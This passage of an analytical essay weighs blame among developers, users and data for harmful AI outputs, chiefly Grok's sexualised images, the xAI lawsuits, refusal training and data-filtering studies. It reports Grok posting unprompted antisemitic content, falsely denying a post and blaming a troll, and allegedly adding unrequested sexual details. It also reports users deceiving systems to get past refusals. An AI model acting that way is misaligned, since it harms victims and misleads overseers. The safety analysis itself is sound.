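Child-safety organisations have used the idea of composition in their advice. In April 2024 Thorn, a nonprofit that develops technology against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, a group that promotes responsible technology, published principles for AI companies. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) says a model may become able to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) because its training data contains such material or, "for some models", because it combines adult sexual content with non-sexual depictions of children. The paper therefore tells developers to remove CSAM from the data and also to address the risk of having depictions of children alongside adult sexual content. A one-page guide from Thorn more bluntly tells developers to separate the two in image, video and audio data.

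A year and a half later, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) reported that several leading companies said they had filtered abuse material out of their datasets. It warned that this "isn't enough", because a model may produce abusive images without having trained on any, and called on more companies to address the combination of separately learned content.

To keep a model from combining two kinds of content, a developer probably has to leave one of them out of the training data, so that the model never learns both. Removing only the pictures that contain both is unlikely to be enough. Okawa's training data had triangles in some pictures and blue in others, but never together, and the model combined them anyway. The multiplication rule gives a reason to expect that leaving one kind out would help, since a model cannot succeed at a combination more often than at its weakest part. Direct tests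 of filtering are needed to show whether this works in realistic models.

A model trained without images of children cannot illustrate a school brochure, and one trained without images of naked adults may draw bodies badly. Which to leave out also depends on the product. When users can upload photographs, a photograph can supply the child, so leaving children out of the training data does much less to prevent the combination. For an editing tool like Grok's, it is more useful to leave out adult sexual content, which the model would otherwise add to the photograph.

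### The March 2026 complaint against xAI

The complaint that Lieff Cabraser filed for the Tennessee teenagers (5:26-cv-02246) uses the same idea to argue that xAI was at fault. Paragraphs 18 to 24 start from the claim that the image is the model's own creation, then describe what a careful company would do. According to the complaint, companies that follow the industry's standards try to prevent all sexualised images of real people, because the ability to make them cannot be confined to images of adults. The lawyers name Thorn and All Tech Is Human among the bodies that set these standards, which require companies to anticipate such threats at every stage and to filter sexual and abusive content out of the training data.

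This argument works even if xAI never trained on an abuse image, provided it had reason to know what its model could do. The lawyers allege elsewhere in the complaint that xAI knew and released Grok anyway. Two of their thirteen counts concern defective design, and one of those two is based on negligence.

The experiments don't fully support the claim that the ability "cannot" be confined to adults. Jeong and colleagues found many combinations that models fail to make, and Thorn limits its warning to some models. The lawyers can't mean the claim entirely literally, because they also list prompt filters, system prompts and classifiers that check finished images, which would be pointless if nothing could prevent the output. The claim makes more sense for a model without those safeguards. If such a model can sexualise adults, a developer should assume that it can sexualise children too.

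The complaint says that models typically generate images by diffusion, but it later quotes xAI's description of Aurora, Grok's earlier image model, as "autoregressive", meaning that it generates an image piece by piece. If those pieces were discrete tokens, the results of Farid and colleagues suggest that Aurora may have been worse at combining parts than the diffusion models in most of these experiments. This is weak evidence about a model with training data as varied as Aurora's, but it is a reason to test the model in question instead of relying on the general theory.

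The lawyers may also overstate how settled the standards were. One standard they cite, from the engineering association IEEE, was still a draft six months before the complaint. According to Thorn, the working group had voted in September 2025 to send it to ballot. The principles of April 2024 were voluntary commitments. *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) names ten companies in the alliance, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, but not xAI. xAI had therefore made no such promise, though anyone building an image generator could read the published warning.

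### What composition means for blame

A developer whose training data contained no abuse images can fully rebut the accusation that it trained on them, but it has a much weaker defense against the accusation that it released a model likely to produce them. The absence of such images does not excuse the developer if it put both parts into the data and could foresee that the model would combine them and that some users would ask it to. On this view, blame depends on foreseeability, which theories of responsibility treat in different ways, whereas in the earlier argument it depended on the training data.

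The evidence of what developers could foresee is strongest for those who signed the principles. Thorn's *Three-Month Report Card* (2024) reproduces their commitment, which states the combination risk outright, so none of them could say after April 2024 that the idea was new to them. Stability AI contributed to the principles and joined the alliance, but it had released Stable Diffusion 1.0 in 2022, and the principles are not evidence of what it knew then. For xAI, the best evidence may be its own advertising. It uses a folded-paper Cybertruck to promote its model's ability to combine things, so it can hardly claim to be surprised by that ability.

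Developers can reasonably reply that almost any general image model can combine parts, and that people want such models for that reason. A model that could draw only the pairings in its training data would be useless to an illustrator who needs a blue horse in glasses. If the ability to combine were itself a fault, every developer of a capable model would be guilty of it, whether careful or reckless.

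I think this reply succeeds against anyone who points to the ability and stops there.

This view does much less to excuse a developer who chose the training material. Any good model can combine things it learned separately, but the developer decides whether to train one model on both adult sexual content and pictures of children, and which safeguards to add. A company that needed both kinds of material, tested the model and blocked the abusive combination has a defence that a company that did none of this lacks, even if their models have the same ability.

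The experiments also weaken the reply's premise. Models combine some things easily and others hardly at all, so a developer cannot learn from the literature whether its own model will combine a particular pair and has to test it. Thorn recommends repeated stress tests during development, arguing that abusers will try the model anyway. But the law restricts who may create or handle CSAM, even for testing, and Thorn wants governments and companies to arrange lawful ways to test. Until they do, many developers cannot directly check for the combination that worries them most, so the earlier choice of training data matters more.

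## The view that instructions and refusals decide what a model produces

On this view, a model's output depends on what the user asks for and on whether the model declines. One person might ask an image generator for a blue horse in glasses while another asks it for a sexualised picture of a neighbour, and the generator might produce both. Neither the training data nor the model's ability to combine parts can explain the difference, because both people used the same trained parameters and only their requests differed. Many people who hold this view go on to blame the user.

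The view has a sound basis in how models work. A trained model doesn't have one fixed tendency to produce harm. It assigns probabilities to possible responses, and each prompt gives a different set of probabilities. How often harm appears in a product therefore depends on what people ask:

*harmful share of outputs = (share of requests seeking harm × rate of compliance) + (share of other requests × rate of unrequested harm)*

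Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 1,000 is for a forbidden picture and the product complies with 5% of these. Suppose it also produces a forbidden picture for one ordinary request in 100,000. A million requests then yield about 50 forbidden pictures for people who wanted them and 10 for people who did not. Almost everyone else uses the product without learning that it can make such pictures. If the company loosens its refusals and filters so that the product complies with 90% of requests for forbidden pictures, the total rises from 60 to 910, with no change to the training data.

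Real products can change quickly in this way, as Grok's output on X did in January 2026, apparently without retraining. Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, recalls that in 2025 Grok answered questions on nearly any topic with warnings about "white genocide". xAI blamed an employee who had tampered with the system prompt. The training data alone would not explain that episode.

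The two factors in the first bracket also affect each other. Lawfare reports that requests for undressed images spiked once people realised that Grok would make them, reaching 6,700 an hour by some researchers' estimates. Some of those people might never have asked a product that they expected to refuse. So the number of harmful requests depends partly on what the company permits, as well as on the users.

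### X's warning and the pen comparison

The best-known statement of this view is a post from early January 2026 in which the X user DogeDesigner compared Grok to a pen, according to Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026). Outlook Money quotes a milder sentence from the same post: "What you get depends a lot on what you put in."

Elon Musk replied beneath it on 3 January, warning that making illegal content with Grok would have the same consequences as uploading it. X's safety team then repeated the warning and added that X removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts and works with law enforcement where necessary. New terms of service, in force from 15 January, made users responsible for the AI content they create.

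The milder sentence is true, and the formula above shows why. The comparison with a pen goes further by implying that a tool's maker has no influence over what a particular user does with it. Belanger objected that a pen doesn't fill in details its holder never specified. Salvaggio adds that many products rewrite the user's prompt before passing it to the image generator, so the words that produce the picture may not be the user's. Grok also posts its pictures on X itself, while Photoshop leaves publishing to the user.

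That last difference also undermines the comparison with uploading. When someone uploads an illegal image, X hosts a picture that another person made, but when someone asks Grok for one, xAI's system makes the picture and Grok's account publishes it. According to The Week (2026), the Indian politician Priyanka Chaturvedi complained that Grok was "enabling such behaviour by adhering to such requests". India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to take down unlawful content and review how it governs Grok.

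The American Spectator's *Blame Everyone for Grok's Perverted Porn Problem* considers a hammer instead of a pen and finds that the comparison fails. A manufacturer can hardly design a hammer that works on nails but not on people, whereas Google and OpenAI had already restricted their image tools. We excuse toolmakers partly because they can't prevent misuse without ruining the tool. That excuse is weaker when a company can prevent much of the misuse with little harm to the tool, although no safeguard stops every determined user.

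### How a developer trains a model to refuse

A model fresh from pretraining continues text as its training data makes likely, so it may respond to a request for dangerous instructions by giving them. The developer has to train it to respond differently. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model that is now old, but it gives an unusually clear account of this training, with answers from before and after.

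OpenAI first trained the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses that human raters prefer. After this training, the model still gave advice on committing crimes and sometimes refused harmless requests. OpenAI traced such faults partly to vague instructions to the raters.

OpenAI therefore added a second source of reward. A separate copy of GPT-4 used a human-written rubric to classify each response as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, forbidden content, or a safe answer. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering requests that were certainly safe.

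An early version of GPT-4, asked how to make a dangerous chemical at home, gave the steps. The version released in March 2023 apologised and declined. But the early version refused to tell someone where to buy cheap cigarettes, while a later one warned about smoking and then suggested duty-free shops. The early refusal shows that the early version had already had some safety training, so these comparisons understate how much post-training can change a model's answers.

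OpenAI also reports that GPT-4 complied with forbidden requests 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. When given a standard set of text openings that researchers use to provoke abusive language, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Because these figures come from two different models, they don't isolate the effect of the new rewards, but they support the claim that most users of a carefully trained model rarely see content in the harmful category.

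### Why the ability can survive a refusal

Reward changes how probable a response is. In one standard form of this training, the developer also penalises the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour, and the ideal result has a simple formula:

*new probability of a response = old probability × e^(reward ÷ β) ÷ a constant*

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that before this training, a model answered a certain harmful request 90% of the time and refused it 10% of the time. If a refusal earns a reward of 1, an answer earns 0, and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a refusal by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The probability of an answer then falls from 90% to about 1 in 2,450.

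That greatly changes what the model tends to produce, but no finite reward can bring the probability to zero. Real networks only approximate the formula, and they learn from a limited set of prompts. If a request looks unlike the ones the developer rewarded the model for refusing, the model may respond much as it would have before that training.

OpenAI's results fit this account. GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after training from human feedback, so the training left its general knowledge intact. Exams don't test forbidden knowledge, but OpenAI also concedes that its measures only make it harder to elicit bad behaviour and that "doing so is still possible". It also recommends monitoring for abuse.

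Newer products rely heavily on such outer layers. In OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT's image generator, blocks stopped most attempts to get sexual pictures. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove both the outer layers and the refusals, so refusals are dependable only while the company controls the model.

Instructions and refusals therefore explain a good deal about what a model tends to produce, but much less about what it can produce. A user who gets past a refusal gets a forbidden picture only if the model can make one. If it could not, the company would not need the refusal.

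### Why the company shares the blame

This account of behaviour does not by itself justify blaming the user, because the companies set up the refusals, the system prompt and the filters. If these decide what a model produces, they are as good a reason to consider the company's responsibility as the user's.

Salvaggio thinks that one line in Grok's public system prompt may have weakened its other instructions about child abuse material. The line stated that certain words for young people do not necessarily mean that a person is underage. He also notes that Grok labelled some images as not safe for work and hid them behind a click. xAI therefore had a classifier that could recognise such images, and chose to label them when it could have blocked them.

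When a user asks plainly for a harmful image and the system supplies it, the user is to blame for asking, but the company cannot say that the user overcame a safeguard. Many of the January images came from such requests. According to Lawfare, people could ask for them in a short public reply to the victim's own post. Musk said on 14 January that Grok refuses illegal requests and that "adversarial hacking" may occasionally produce something unexpected. This may describe some cases, but it doesn't explain the requests that Grok did not refuse.

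The case for blaming the user is much stronger when the user lied to the system or kept trying to get around its refusals. xAI says it has found such a user.

### xAI's suit against Terry Harwood

On 14 July 2026 xAI sued Terry Wayne Harwood, a South Carolina man, in federal court in Texas. Police had arrested him in February on several counts of alleged sexual exploitation of a minor. *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* (Maruf, 2026) describes the case as one of the first that a technology company has brought against a user for making explicit content with AI.

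xAI alleges that Harwood uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children to two accounts between 8 December 2025 and 18 February 2026, as Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* reports, and had Grok turn them into sexual images. Its lawyers write that he opened accounts under false identities and "designed misleading prompts to circumvent Grok's built-in safeguards". They say that Grok refused and that he kept submitting altered prompts. The company wants damages, a permanent ban and a declaration that he broke its terms of service. It also wants him to cover its losses if his alleged victims sue it, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026). Stanciuc reports that Harwood had not publicly responded.

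If the allegations are true, Harwood is to blame. He would have known from the system's repeated messages that the company forbade what he was doing, and he would have used deception to get the output anyway. Stanciuc reads the complaint as an attempt to move responsibility "from the system to the person at the keyboard".

The complaint shifts less of the blame than that phrase suggests. xAI is suing over broken terms of service, and a court can find that Harwood broke them without deciding whether the safeguards were adequate. xAI's lawyers also call Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", which is hard to reconcile with their account of its refusals, because a neutral tool doesn't restrict how people use it. Once a company has trained its product to refuse some requests, people can reasonably ask how well it does so.

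A company can also easily foresee that some users will keep trying after a refusal. Suppose a safeguard misses one attempt in 100 and the attempts are independent. A user who tries ten times has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance. A company that knows its safeguard's failure rate can calculate this risk and suspend accounts after repeated refusals. The conduct that xAI describes lasted more than ten weeks, including five weeks after the restrictions of 14 January. xAI's share of the blame depends heavily on when it noticed the refusals on Harwood's accounts and what it did then.

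Tech Brew compares the case with a 2024 case in which Microsoft sued a group it accused of stealing access keys and hacking its image service. There is no evidence that Harwood hacked anything. He allegedly used the same text box as everyone else. The product already had a "Spicy Mode" for explicit images and video, which xAI had introduced in August 2025.

xAI supports its case with figures on enforcement. By its count, in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, leading to at least 244 arrests. These figures show substantial effort, but they can't show what share of abusive requests the system stopped, because nobody outside the company knows how many there were. The plaintiffs in the class action against xAI tell a different story about one user. According to Deepfake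 Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot* (2026), they allege that one plaintiff's stepfather made thousands of abusive images with Grok and that xAI sent a single report, containing only the innocent original photograph. If he did make thousands, it is hard to call the result a rare failure of a working safeguard.

### The misuse defence in Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI has made a similar argument about text, in a case where the user was also the person harmed. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Their claims in *Raine v. OpenAI* include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

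In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed the harm, at least in part, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product (quoted in PC Gamer). Its lawyers said that he broke the terms of use and disguised his intentions to get round the safety filters, and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

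Defendants often list every defence they might need, and OpenAI's defences require different evidence. A use can break the rules and still be foreseeable. OpenAI can use the 100 referrals to argue that its safeguards were working and that Adam went around them. But the referrals also make it harder to argue that his use was unforeseeable, because the system detected signs of danger each time it offered help, and a company might be expected to do more than repeat the offer.

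The case also differs from Harwood's because the user, a boy who concealed his intentions while in distress, was someone the safeguards were meant to protect. Getting round a refusal may count as misuse under a contract in both cases, but it is a reason for moral blame only in Harwood's, where a man deceived a system in order to abuse other people.

No court is reported to have ruled on the misuse defence. By 1 December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

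### Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok's account on X posted antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI stopped Grok's text replies that evening. The episode helps test the view because xAI investigated it and published its explanation.

Musk gave the first explanation, and he largely blamed users. He wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please", according to Engadget's *Elon Musk is trying to blame Grok's Nazi rants* (2025). Late on 11 July xAI apologised and gave a fuller account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. The company said an update on the night of 7 July had brought some old instructions back into use, and they stayed active for 16 hours.

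To find the lines responsible, xAI ran ablations, removing one part of the system at a time to see whether the behaviour changed. It identified three instructions to Grok: to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging.

| Possible source | xAI's account | Who controlled it |
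|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Three old lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its usual standards | xAI |
| Users' prompts | Some prompts drew out extreme opinions, because Grok was too compliant | The users, and xAI for the compliance |
| Posts on X | Grok copied the tone of earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones | The people who wrote them, and xAI for telling Grok to follow them |
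| The trained model | The cause was "independent of the underlying language model" | xAI |

The ablations are good evidence that the instructions made a difference, and they support the view that the same trained model behaves very differently under different instructions. Nobody has published this kind of test for Grok's sexualised images.

But none of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. The hateful content had to come from somewhere else, either from the posts Grok was answering or from what it had learned in training. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, pointed to training in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), noting that language models start by learning from unfiltered internet data. PolitiFact thought that Grok's training and the material it gathers had both probably played a part.

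xAI's statement that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) prints, is therefore true in a limited sense. The model was the same on 6 July as on 8 July, so it can't explain why the posts began when they did. It may still explain why these instructions produced Nazi slogans rather than mere rudeness. On the day itself, xAI had said that it would "update the model where training could be improved", which suggests that it saw some room for improvement there.

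The list of instructions may also be incomplete. On 8 July xAI removed from Grok's system prompt an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims, but that line is not among the three xAI later blamed. When users asked, Grok first denied making one of the posts and then attributed it to a troll. These replies are not evidence of why the post appeared, since a chatbot has no record of what caused its outputs and can produce a plausible story about them.

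Users who baited Grok into praising Hitler deserve some blame for it, but none for the Nazi references that appeared without any prompting. As far as xAI's account shows, the users who baited Grok didn't deceive anyone. They wrote hateful posts, and Grok followed its instructions to match their tone.

Harwell and Tiku observe in *Grok's Nazi tirade sparks debate* that a "tech company employee" who behaved like this would soon be out of a job. Since nobody can hold a chatbot to account in that way, people have to take responsibility, and xAI's apology in effect accepted much of it. Six months later, when the outputs were images that users had requested, the company addressed its public warnings to the users.

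### Requested outputs and false context in the developers' own rules

Some developers draw the same distinctions in their published rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". In the February 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI treated harm from following a harmful instruction as a separate risk from harm caused by the model's own mistakes or by its pursuing the wrong goal. The remedy for a harmful instruction is to decline it, at least in part. For the other risks there may be no bad request to decline, so the model has to behave well without being told to.

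Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, holds Claude to a higher standard for outputs that nobody requested than for those that a user or a deploying company requested. By that standard, the unprompted Nazi references were worse failures than the ones users coaxed out. The same would apply if, as Jess Asato alleges, Grok added elements to images of her that no user had requested.

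Anthropic's constitution also covers users who lie. Someone might claim to be a doctor to get information about doses, and Claude usually cannot check. The constitution allows Claude to act on a reasonable reading of what it has been told. If the story was false, at least part of the responsibility for any harm shifts to the person who told it. We treat a pharmacist who fills a well-forged prescription similarly, provided the pharmacist took reasonable care. The word "part" leaves some responsibility with the company whenever the story should not have been convincing.

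Neither company lets a model produce sexual material involving children, regardless of the story that accompanies the request. Anthropic lists generating it among the few things that Claude must never do, whatever the context or instructions. OpenAI's 2025 rules allowed a model to transform many kinds of sensitive material that a user supplied, such as by translating it, but made no such exception for sexual content involving minors. Under rules like these, a misleading prompt should not affect whether the model produces such material. If it does, the user is to blame for the deception, and the developer still has to explain why it worked.

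## Whether removing a category from image training removes the ability

A developer would have much less need of refusals if filtering a category out of the training data left the model unable to produce it. How well filtering works also matters to the argument from outputs to data, which depends on how often a model produces a category without having been trained on examples of it. Stability AI tried filtering on a commercial scale in 2022, and researchers have since compared otherwise identical models trained on filtered and unfiltered images.

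### Sexual images from Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI trained version 2 of Stable Diffusion from scratch on part of LAION-5B, leaving out every image to which a classifier gave more than a 0.1 probability of being pornographic (Stability AI, *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*). This strict threshold also removed a great deal of harmless material and "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset" (Stability AI, *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22*, 2022), so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Fortune (2022) reports that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users it had to choose between preventing images of children and preventing pornography, a choice much like the one Thorn later gave developers.

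Version 2 could still produce sexual images. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) compared it with version 1.4 on prompts collected from a public website. For prompts in the sexual category, classifiers flagged 35% of version 1.4's images and 29% of version 2.0's. Across all seven categories, including violence and hate, the figures were 39% and 40%. The classifiers wrongly flag some harmless images, so the true rates are probably lower for both versions. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) also found that version 2.0 could generate nudity.

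The filter made a much bigger difference to prompts that contained a country's name and the word "body" but asked for nothing sexual, where the share of images flagged fell from 36% to 12%. Version 1.4 had learned to associate such prompts with nudity from its training data. When Schramowski's team looked up the LAION images closest to such captions, an average of 22% showed nudity. Filtering therefore reduced the model's tendency to produce sexual content more than its ability to do so, since it cut such content by two thirds when the prompt didn't request it but by only about a sixth when the prompt leaned towards it.

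Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, ran 1,334 prompts, most of them sexual, through three versions of Stable Diffusion. The average share of flagged images fell from 20.9% for version 1.5 to 14.4% for version 2.1 and 11.3% for the later XL. Version 2.1 doesn't fully test the strict filter, because Stability AI raised the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.98 for the last part of its training, which readmitted all images except those the classifier scored above 0.98.

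People's use of the models changed far more than these scores did. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports 128 search results for sexual content made with version 2 on a large site for sharing image models and their output, compared with more than 179,000 for version 1 and more than 300,000 for Stable Diffusion XL. These counts measure people's choices rather than each model's ability.

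Stable Diffusion XL had the lowest score in the tests by Wu and colleagues but the most sexual content on the sharing site. Both findings can be true because the team tested the model as Stability AI released it, while much of the material on the site probably comes from copies that users had fine-tuned. Stability AI did not disclose how it filtered XL's data. Wu and colleagues guess that the company removed sexual content, while Kamachee and colleagues guess that it had started including such content again.

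Filtering seems to have made version 2 too inconvenient for most people who wanted sexual images, without removing the model's ability to produce them. The versions also differ in other ways, including the network that processes the prompt, so filtering may not be the only cause.

### One model trained on seven collections

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) changed only the training images. They started with 7.94 million captioned pictures, all made by other image generators. The classifier LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of these, or 1.2%, as unsafe. Its nine categories include nudity, violence, weapons and hate.

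The researchers removed the flagged images to make a collection that was 0% unsafe, and added copies of them to make collections that were 5% and 9.6% unsafe. Three other collections had only one million or 100,000 images. Each of the seven models produced 10,000 images, 1,000 from ordinary prompts and 9,000 from prompts meant to bring out unsafe content. This table shows how LlavaGuard rated the images from the four models trained on the largest collections.

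| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Ordinary prompts | Prompts seeking unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Training data affects how often a model produces unsafe outputs, but the model trained on none of the flagged images still did so at more than 60% of the rate of the model with the most contaminated training data.

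With ordinary prompts, the classifier labeled about 1% of outputs unsafe whatever the training data, which is roughly its error rate. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that people who don't want unsafe content won't notice contamination in the training data. This may depend on the captions. In LAION, harmless phrases often accompanied nudity, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity when given such phrases. The overall rates also don't measure what typical users would see, because nine in ten test prompts were meant to produce unsafe content.

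The effect levels off quickly. Friedrich's team summarise it with a curve, where *p* is the unsafe percentage of the training images:

*unsafe outputs (%) = 16.6 + 10.6 × p¹·¹⁶ ÷ (1.2¹·¹⁶ + p¹·¹⁶)*

The second term reaches half its maximum when *p* is 1.2, and the total never exceeds 27.2%. The fit is rough, since it gives 21.9% at a share of 1.2%, where the researchers measured 20.6%. Still, it implies that a developer who halves a large share of unsafe images gains almost nothing. Most of the benefit comes from removing the last percent or so, which is the hardest part for a filter to find.

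The exact figures depend on chance and on the classifier. When the researchers trained five models on the 0% collection from different random starting points and tested each one five times, the rate of unsafe outputs averaged 17.7% but ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%. Five models with a 1.2% share averaged 21.8% and varied much less, so the difference between the two groups is real. The other three classifiers gave different rates from LlavaGuard, ranging from 9.2% to 19.3% for the original 0% model, but with every classifier the rate was higher at 1.2% than at 0%, and higher again at 5%.

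A model three times as large gave nearly the same results, 16.3% when trained without the flagged images and 19.7% when trained with them. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality, though here it removed only about one image in 80.

### The same 96,000 images in a smaller collection

Adding unsafe images to a collection raises both their number and their share of the total. To find out which matters, Friedrich and colleagues put all 96,000 flagged images into a collection of one million. This kept their number the same but raised their share from 1.2% to 9.6%, and unsafe outputs rose from 20.6% to 26.2%.

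In the reverse experiment, they kept the share of unsafe images at 1.2% and varied the number. A model trained on one million images, about 12,000 of them unsafe, produced 21.5% unsafe outputs. A model trained on eight times as many unsafe images produced 20.6%, which was not a statistically significant difference. With only 100,000 training images in total, the rate was 23.5%, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety in such a small collection.

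The fixed length of training helps explain why the share of unsafe images matters. Each model trained for 100,000 steps on 256 images at a time, or 25.6 million images in all, counting repeats. In the large collection, each image came up about three times, and unsafe images accounted for some 310,000 of the total. In the collection of one million, each image came up about 26 times, and the same unsafe images accounted for 2.5 million, about eight times as many.

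This leaves open whether the share itself matters or only the total number of viewings. To test this, the researchers trained another model with a share of 0.6% for twice the usual time. Doubling the viewings barely changed the rate of unsafe outputs, from 18.4% to 18.8%, whereas doubling the share to 1.2% added 1.6 points. That supports the share as the cause, but only one model was trained for longer, and the differences are small.

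This result doesn't establish whether the abuse images in LAION-5B affected what the models could draw. Those images made up about one link in 2.6 million, and the smallest share above zero in this experiment was more than 10,000 times larger. Even so few images may have had an effect, because the shapes experiment suggests that about ten examples can sometimes be enough to learn a component.

### Why nudity follows the data and hate does not

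The categories responded very differently. This table shows how many of each model's 10,000 outputs LlavaGuard flagged in six of them.

| Category | Share of the 96,000 unsafe images | Outputs at 0% | At 1.2% | At 5% | At 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 271 | 454 | 506 | 507 |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 239 | 320 | 370 | 388 |
| Violence | 14.3% | 498 | 547 | 642 | 711 |
| Weapons or drugs | 37.5% | 292 | 372 | 372 | 368 |
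| Hate | 3.2% | 57 | 45 | 99 | 121 |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 23 | 18 | 82 | 60 |

Across all seven models, nudity and sexual content rose almost in step with the unsafe share, while hate and self-harm showed no significant relationship to it. Friedrich and colleagues' explanation is that a model must have learned what a naked body looks like to draw one, and it learns that mainly from pictures. Whether a picture is hateful usually depends on how its contents relate to each other and to the viewer. A picture of a crowd jeering at one person, for example, contains only people, who appear throughout any large collection. Unlike removing nudity, removing hateful scenes therefore leaves the components in the training data and takes away only their combinations.

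The explanation is plausible, but this experiment is a weak test of the part about hate. The original collection had only about 3,000 hateful images and 190 of self-harm, and the researchers raised the shares by copying them, hundreds of times each for self-harm. A model learns less from a copy than from a new example. Hateful outputs also more than doubled between 0% and 9.6%, a larger proportional rise than for nudity, though the starting rate was so low that chance could explain some of the increase. A collection with 100,000 varied hateful images might have shown a clear effect.

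The explanation probably doesn't apply to hate symbols. A model must learn a symbol's specific shape from somewhere, so removing hate symbols from the training images should work more like removing nudity.

Weapons and drugs made up the largest share of the unsafe images but added less than nudity did. This may be because weapons also appear in many pictures that a classifier labels harmless, such as museum displays and fantasy art, so the model could learn their shapes without the flagged images.

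### What the remaining 16.6% proves

Friedrich's team call the rate that remains at 0% the floor. They think it comes largely from composition, in which the model builds unsafe pictures out of individually safe ones. They tested several of the other possible sources.

The filter may have missed unsafe images. At least two of the other three classifiers considered 1.0% of the filtered collection unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues call this far too little to explain the floor, but in their main experiment a share of 1.2% was enough to add four percentage points. They got better evidence by removing every image that any of the four classifiers had flagged, another 14.7% of the collection, and training a new model. Still, 13.6% of its outputs were unsafe. Leftover images therefore explain part of the floor but probably not most of it, unless all four classifiers miss the same unsafe images.

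Training on generated pictures isn't the cause of the floor either, since a model trained on 1.5 million real photographs from the web, filtered with LlavaGuard, had a higher one, at 23.1%. The set of photographs was smaller, but that can't explain the increase, because an even smaller set of generated pictures gave 15.3%. The increase is still hard to interpret, because the photographs differ from the generated pictures in so many ways.

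Knowledge could also have come from the text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into numbers for the image model. Its developers had trained it on other data, and Friedrich's team used it unchanged, so the "0%" describes only the training images. With a different encoder called CLIP, the floor was 14.7%, and with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to drop unsafe associations, it was 9.6%. The encoder therefore accounts for about a third of the floor in the CLIP model. Friedrich's team also looked for a single feature in their usual encoder that marked prompts as unsafe, but removing it did not lower the rate.

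Information about the removed categories could also have reached the model in two other ways that are harder to rule out. During training, the researchers judged and guided the model with existing vision networks that had learned from pictures outside the collection. The training pictures themselves came from the FLUX and Midjourney generators, whose own training data may have included all nine categories. A picture that passes every filter could still carry a trace of what its generator had learned.

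Finally, "unsafe" means only that a classifier flagged the image. The four classifiers' estimates of the floor differ by a factor of two, and errors are likely to be more common when a prompt asks for borderline content. Nudity and sexual content make up less than a third of the floor, while violence, weapons and disasters make up more than half. A model can easily assemble a battle from soldiers, smoke and ruined buildings, but that is weak evidence that it can infer what an unclothed body looks like.

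Even so, the experiment helps us better estimate how much we can infer about a model's training data from its output. The model trained with no flagged images produced 271 pictures that the classifier labelled as nudity, and the model trained with a 1.2% share produced 454. If we start by assuming that one such picture is equally likely to have come from either model, these counts raise the probability that it came from the model with unsafe training images to 454 ÷ (454 + 271), or 0.63. A single picture is therefore weak evidence. The rate over thousands of outputs is much stronger evidence, but interpreting it requires a comparable model with known training data.

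Friedrich works for Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX and supplied some of the computing power for the study. A developer of image models benefits from the finding that models trained on filtered data can still produce unsafe outputs. But developers also have less excuse for not filtering, because filtering reduced unsafe outputs in the study with no visible loss of quality. The team has released the models and labels to researchers, who can check the results.

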